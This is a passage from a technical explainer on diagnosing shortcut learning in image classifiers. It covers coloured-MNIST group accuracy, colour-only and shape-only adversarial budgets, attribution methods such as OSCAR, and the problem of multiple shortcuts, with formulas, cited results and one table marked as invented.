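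An average over all digits can hide a failure on one combination, such as red 3s. Worst-group accuracy, which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, use as a baseline test, is the lowest accuracy in any group, with the groups formed by label y and shortcut value c as in group DRO:

$$A_{\text{worst}} \;=\; \min_{y,\,c}\ \frac{\#\{\text{images in group } (y,c) \text{ that the model classifies as } y\}}{\#\{\text{images in group } (y,c)\}}$$

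Ten digits and ten colours give 100 groups. If each of the 10,000 MNIST test digits gets one random colour, each group has about 100 images. For a model with a true accuracy of 95% in every group, the lowest measured group accuracy would typically be about 89% by chance alone. Painting every digit in all ten colours gives about 1,000 images per group and raises that lowest accuracy to about 93%.

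The problem is harder to fix in photographs and medical scans. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) found that their validation sets had too few images without the usual shortcut to choose reliably between models.

Low accuracy on recoloured digits can have causes other than a colour shortcut. Navy ink is harder to see than white, and some training methods weaken the core feature along with the shortcut, as Hong and colleagues show for penalties on large weights. One control is to test a model trained on unbiased digits, which shows how hard each colour is to read. Another is to check the wrong answers. If the model reads a 3 as an 8 when it is in the colour of 8s and as a 5 when it is in the colour of 5s, the model is following the colour.

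High accuracy doesn't prove that a model ignores colour. The model in the two-feature example had high accuracy even with half its weight on the faint colour.

### Changing only colour or only shape

A restricted budget is the size of the smallest perturbation that forces the target when the attacker may use only some kinds of change. If S(x) is the set of permitted perturbations, then

$$\varepsilon^*_{p,S}(x,t) \;=\; \min_{\delta \in S(x)} \|\delta\|_p$$

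subject to the same conditions on the logits and pixels as before. For a grey digit g painted in colour c, the two useful sets are

$$S_{\text{colour}} = \{\, g\,(c'-c) : c' \in K \,\}, \qquad S_{\text{shape}} = \{\, (g'-g)\,c \,:\, g' \in [0,1]^{784} \,\}$$

where K is a set of permitted colours and g′ is any other grey image. Neither restricted budget can be smaller than ε*, because an unrestricted attacker could use the same perturbation. This gives a free check on the attacks. If the colour-only search succeeds at 0.10 and the unrestricted attack found nothing below 0.12, the unrestricted attack missed a smaller perturbation. If no permitted perturbation produces the target, the restricted budget is infinite.

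K should leave out very dark colours, since painting a digit black erases its shape. One could require at least one colour channel to be 0.5 or higher, the level of teal's brightest channels.

The colour-only search has three unknowns, so it needs no gradients and gradient masking cannot affect it. Steps of 0.02 in each channel give 51³ (about 133,000) candidate colours, few enough to run through a small digit network. Of the colours that make the model predict the target class, the experimenter keeps the one closest to the original and checks whether it resembles that class's usual colour. If it doesn't, the model may be sensitive to an odd colour without using the planted shortcut.

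The shape-only search can use the usual attacks, with gradients computed for the grey image g′ instead of the coloured pixels. Real 8s painted in the colour of the 3 give an upper limit on the smallest shape-only perturbation, as long as the model classifies at least one of them as an 8. If it classifies all of them as 3s, it is relying on colour.

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduced ReColorAdv, an attack on photographs that changes only colour. It applies one function to the colour of every pixel, so pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. To keep the change inconspicuous, it limits the change to each colour channel and penalises treating similar colours differently. The attack reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.0%. Such a function is too flexible for a colour-only test on digits, because it could make a stroke thinner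 by blackening the dim pixels at its edge and leaving the bright ones unchanged.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, tested whether restricted budgets reveal the features a network uses. They trained a network on lists of 100 numbers in which a single direction separated the two classes and the other 99 contained only noise. They then measured untargeted ℓ2 budgets without pixel limits:

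| Permitted directions | Median budget |
|---|---|
| the direction that separates the classes | 2.50 |
| all 99 others | 12.36 |
| 3 random directions | 27.90 |
| 3 random directions, none overlapping with the useful one | 102.0 |

The budget is smallest along the feature that the network uses, as it should be. But the second and fourth rows both exclude that feature, and their budgets still differ by a factor of eight because an attacker with 99 directions has more freedom than one with three. Likewise, a shape-only search has 784 free values and a colour-only search has three, so a smaller shape-only budget doesn't show that shape matters more to the model. It is safer to compare each restricted budget with the same budget for a model trained on unbiased digits.

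Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also measured budgets for smooth and for finely detailed patterns in real images. On MNIST, standard networks had small budgets for smooth patterns and large ones for fine detail. When the researchers swapped the two in the data, the budgets largely swapped as well, so they reflect the data and not just the network's design. Adversarial training raised the budgets for fine detail most, even though on CIFAR-10 the perturbations used in training contained hardly any fine detail. Training attacks can therefore change a model's sensitivity in directions they barely perturb, so the colour-only budget has to be measured and cannot be deduced from the training budget.

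Even when the colour-only budget is infinite, colour can still affect how much the shape must change to flip the answer. To check this, one can measure the shape-only budget twice, once with the digit in its own class's colour and once in the target class's colour. In the two-feature example with half the weight on the faint colour, no colour from the training data flips the answer, but changing to the other class's colour lowers the shape-only budget from 0.25 to 0.15. For a model that ignores colour, the budget would be 0.20 in both colours.

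### Two robust models with the same budget

The following figures are invented. The budgets are the ℓ∞ sizes of perturbations that turn a 3 into an 8, and the accuracies are measured on randomly coloured digits.

| Model | ε* | Colour-only budget | Recoloured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.05 | 0.10 | 40% |
| Robust A | 0.25 | no colour works | 95% |
| Robust B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 35% |

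Robust models A and B have the same ε*, five times that of the standard model. A evidently classifies digits by their shape. Changing a digit's colour is enough to make B misclassify it, and no smaller perturbation works. B is also slightly less accurate on recoloured digits than the standard model. Despite its larger ε*, B relies on the colour shortcut at least as much as the standard model does.

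The standard model's colour-only budget is twice its ε*, so the smallest perturbation must change something besides the colour. But the model's accuracy on recoloured digits is only 40%, so it clearly depends on colour. A colour-only budget above ε* therefore does not prove that a model is free of the shortcut.

### Where the smallest perturbation falls

The smallest perturbation itself contains some evidence. For a shortcut with its own pixels P, such as a corner patch, one can compute the share of the squared ℓ2 size that falls on those pixels. For colour, the equivalent is the share that amounts to repainting the whole digit, where δ_k is the change in colour channel k:

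$$q_{\text{patch}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} \delta_i^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}, \qquad q_{\text{colour}} = \frac{\sum_{k} (g \cdot \delta_k)^2}{\|g\|_2^2\,\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

About 2% of the squared size of random noise falls on a patch of 16 pixels, and only 0.13% falls on repainting, which accounts for 3 of the 2,352 dimensions. Even a 5% share for repainting would therefore be far above chance. These shares work best for perturbations that minimise ℓ2, because an ℓ∞ attack tends to change every pixel by about the same amount, which puts about 2% on the patch whatever the model uses.

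In the linear case without pixel limits, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation is proportional to the weights. The share of its squared size that falls on a feature therefore shows how heavily the model weights that feature, but not how much the feature contributes to the model's answers. With equal weights on shape and colour, half of the squared size falls on colour whether the colour is faint or strong, yet in the two-feature example the faint colour supplies 20% of the score and the strong colour 83%.

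Testing a single perturbation can also miss features that are almost as easy to attack. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest untargeted ℓ2 perturbation of CIFAR-10 images, then the smallest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly, with most of the growth in the first few directions. If the smallest perturbation of a 3 changes its strokes, the smallest one at right angles to it may well change its colour. The experimenter should therefore compute the colour share for several perturbations at right angles to each other, all forcing the same target.

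For a patch, a cheaper test than a search for minimal perturbations is the noise test from the background benchmarks, which *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) applies separately to core and spurious regions. If accuracy falls, the model uses the region with the noise. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds* (2022) combines the two accuracies into a score that allows for a model's general resistance to noise:

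$$\text{RFS} \;=\; \frac{a_{\text{back}} - a_{\text{fore}}}{2\,\min(\bar a,\ 1-\bar a)}$$

Here a_back is the accuracy with noise in the background, a_fore the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā their average. The score runs from −1 (the model is sensitive only to the background) to 1 (only to the object). If accuracy is 90% with noise on the patch and 50% with noise on the digit, the score is 0.67. The test doesn't work for coloured ink, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

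### What people see in the perturbed image

People can sometimes recognise the shortcut in a perturbed image, but usually only if the model is robust. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) illustrates that a targeted attack on a standard model produces fine noise and no features of the target class. Attacking a standard digit classifier that depends entirely on colour may therefore produce an image that doesn't reveal this dependence.

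Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, found real shortcuts this way in a robust ImageNet model. They looked for the perturbation that made the model most confident in the target within a fixed limit, rather than the smallest perturbation. When the target was the "granny smith" apple class, text-like shapes kept appearing in the images. They then checked the training data and found watermarks on 90 of the 1,300 granny smith photographs, 53 from the same photo agency.

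To confirm the suspicion, they added that agency's watermark to the test images. The share of "granny smith" answers that were correct fell from 61.1% to 43.8% for the robust model and from 90.3% to 53.2% for an ordinary one. The ordinary model also used the shortcut they had found through the robust model.

The choice of norm affects what people can recognise. Boreiko and colleagues found that ℓ2 perturbations spread into the background and ℓ1 perturbations turned single pixels into garish dots, so they used a norm in between, ℓ1.5. Eighteen machine learning researchers judged that the images showed meaningful features of the target in 63.1% of cases for ℓ1.5, 64.0% for ℓ2 and 37.5% for ℓ1. Even for ℓ2, they saw no meaningful features in more than a third of cases. Visual inspection is a good way to find possible shortcuts, which a test such as the added watermark can then confirm or rule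 out.

### Attribution maps and OSCAR

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a model's answer and usually display the result as a heatmap. In *Chroma-VAE*, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) pasted a small blue square into most photographs of blond people and trained networks to recognise blond hair. The heatmaps concentrated on the square, most strongly in the networks with the least internal capacity.

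Looking at heatmaps one by one is slow and subjective. OSCAR, which Achara and colleagues published in December 2025, instead compares three models statistically: the model under test, a model trained on the same task with balanced data, and a model trained to predict the suspected shortcut attribute. OSCAR divides every image into regions, ranks the regions by their importance to each model, and takes each region's median rank over the test set. It then computes a partial correlation, which measures how closely the tested model's ranking matches the attribute model's, beyond what the balanced model's ranking explains.

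Achara and colleagues applied OSCAR to hair colour in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, with sex or gender as the shortcut. In the faces and X-rays, 50 of 10,000 training images went against the shortcut. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across the three datasets. As they added more training images that went against the shortcut, the correlations fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces.

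They also used the results to reduce the influence of the suspicious regions in the trained models. On faces, this raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%, while randomly rearranged maps left it at 21.1% on average. This is good evidence that OSCAR found regions that mattered. On X-rays, the same network gained only about four points and a second network lost about one, perhaps because the fluid is not always in the same place.

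A network can encode an attribute without relying on it, so a popular shortcut test, which checks whether the attribute can be predicted from the network's internal features, can be misleading. Gender was almost equally predictable from the features of the biased and the balanced face networks (scores of 0.982 and 0.972, where 1 is perfect), although the balanced one had a much higher worst-group accuracy.

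OSCAR needs aligned images and reasonably accurate attribution maps, and it can miss a shortcut that affects only part of the dataset. MNIST digits are centred, so OSCAR should be suitable for detecting a corner patch. It is a poor choice for coloured ink, because the attribution maps would highlight the strokes whether the model relied on their colour or their shape.

### More than one shortcut

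A model that passes every test for colour may still depend on something else, and reducing its reliance on colour may even have made this worse. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, demonstrated the problem with pictures of city and country cars. In 95% of the training images, the background matched the type of car, and in 95% an object beside the car did, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. One of the remedies they tested discards training images until all groups are the same size. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost when one cue was misleading, and its accuracy when both were:

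| Training | Usual accuracy | Lost, misleading background | Lost, misleading object | Accuracy, both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 15.4 | 11.0 | 28.8% |
| Groups equalised by object | 93.1% | 60.2 | none | 30.7% |
| Groups equalised by background | 92.6% | none | 36.4 | 56.8% |
| Groups equalised by both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 64.8% |

Equalising the groups by object removed the reliance on the object but almost quadrupled the drop in accuracy caused by a misleading background. Worst-group accuracy would barely reflect this, because it depends on the images in which both cues mislead, and accuracy on those rose slightly. Li and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a separate accuracy gap for each shortcut. Equalising by both cues avoided the trade-off but left so few training images that usual accuracy fell to 71.1%.

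For digits, other possible shortcuts include stroke thickness, total ink and position in the frame. Each needs its own altered test set and, where possible, its own restricted perturbation budget. Researchers also have to think of a shortcut before they can test for it. Li and colleagues discovered that ImageNet models associate watermarks with cardboard boxes, and adding a transparent watermark to every test image lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%.
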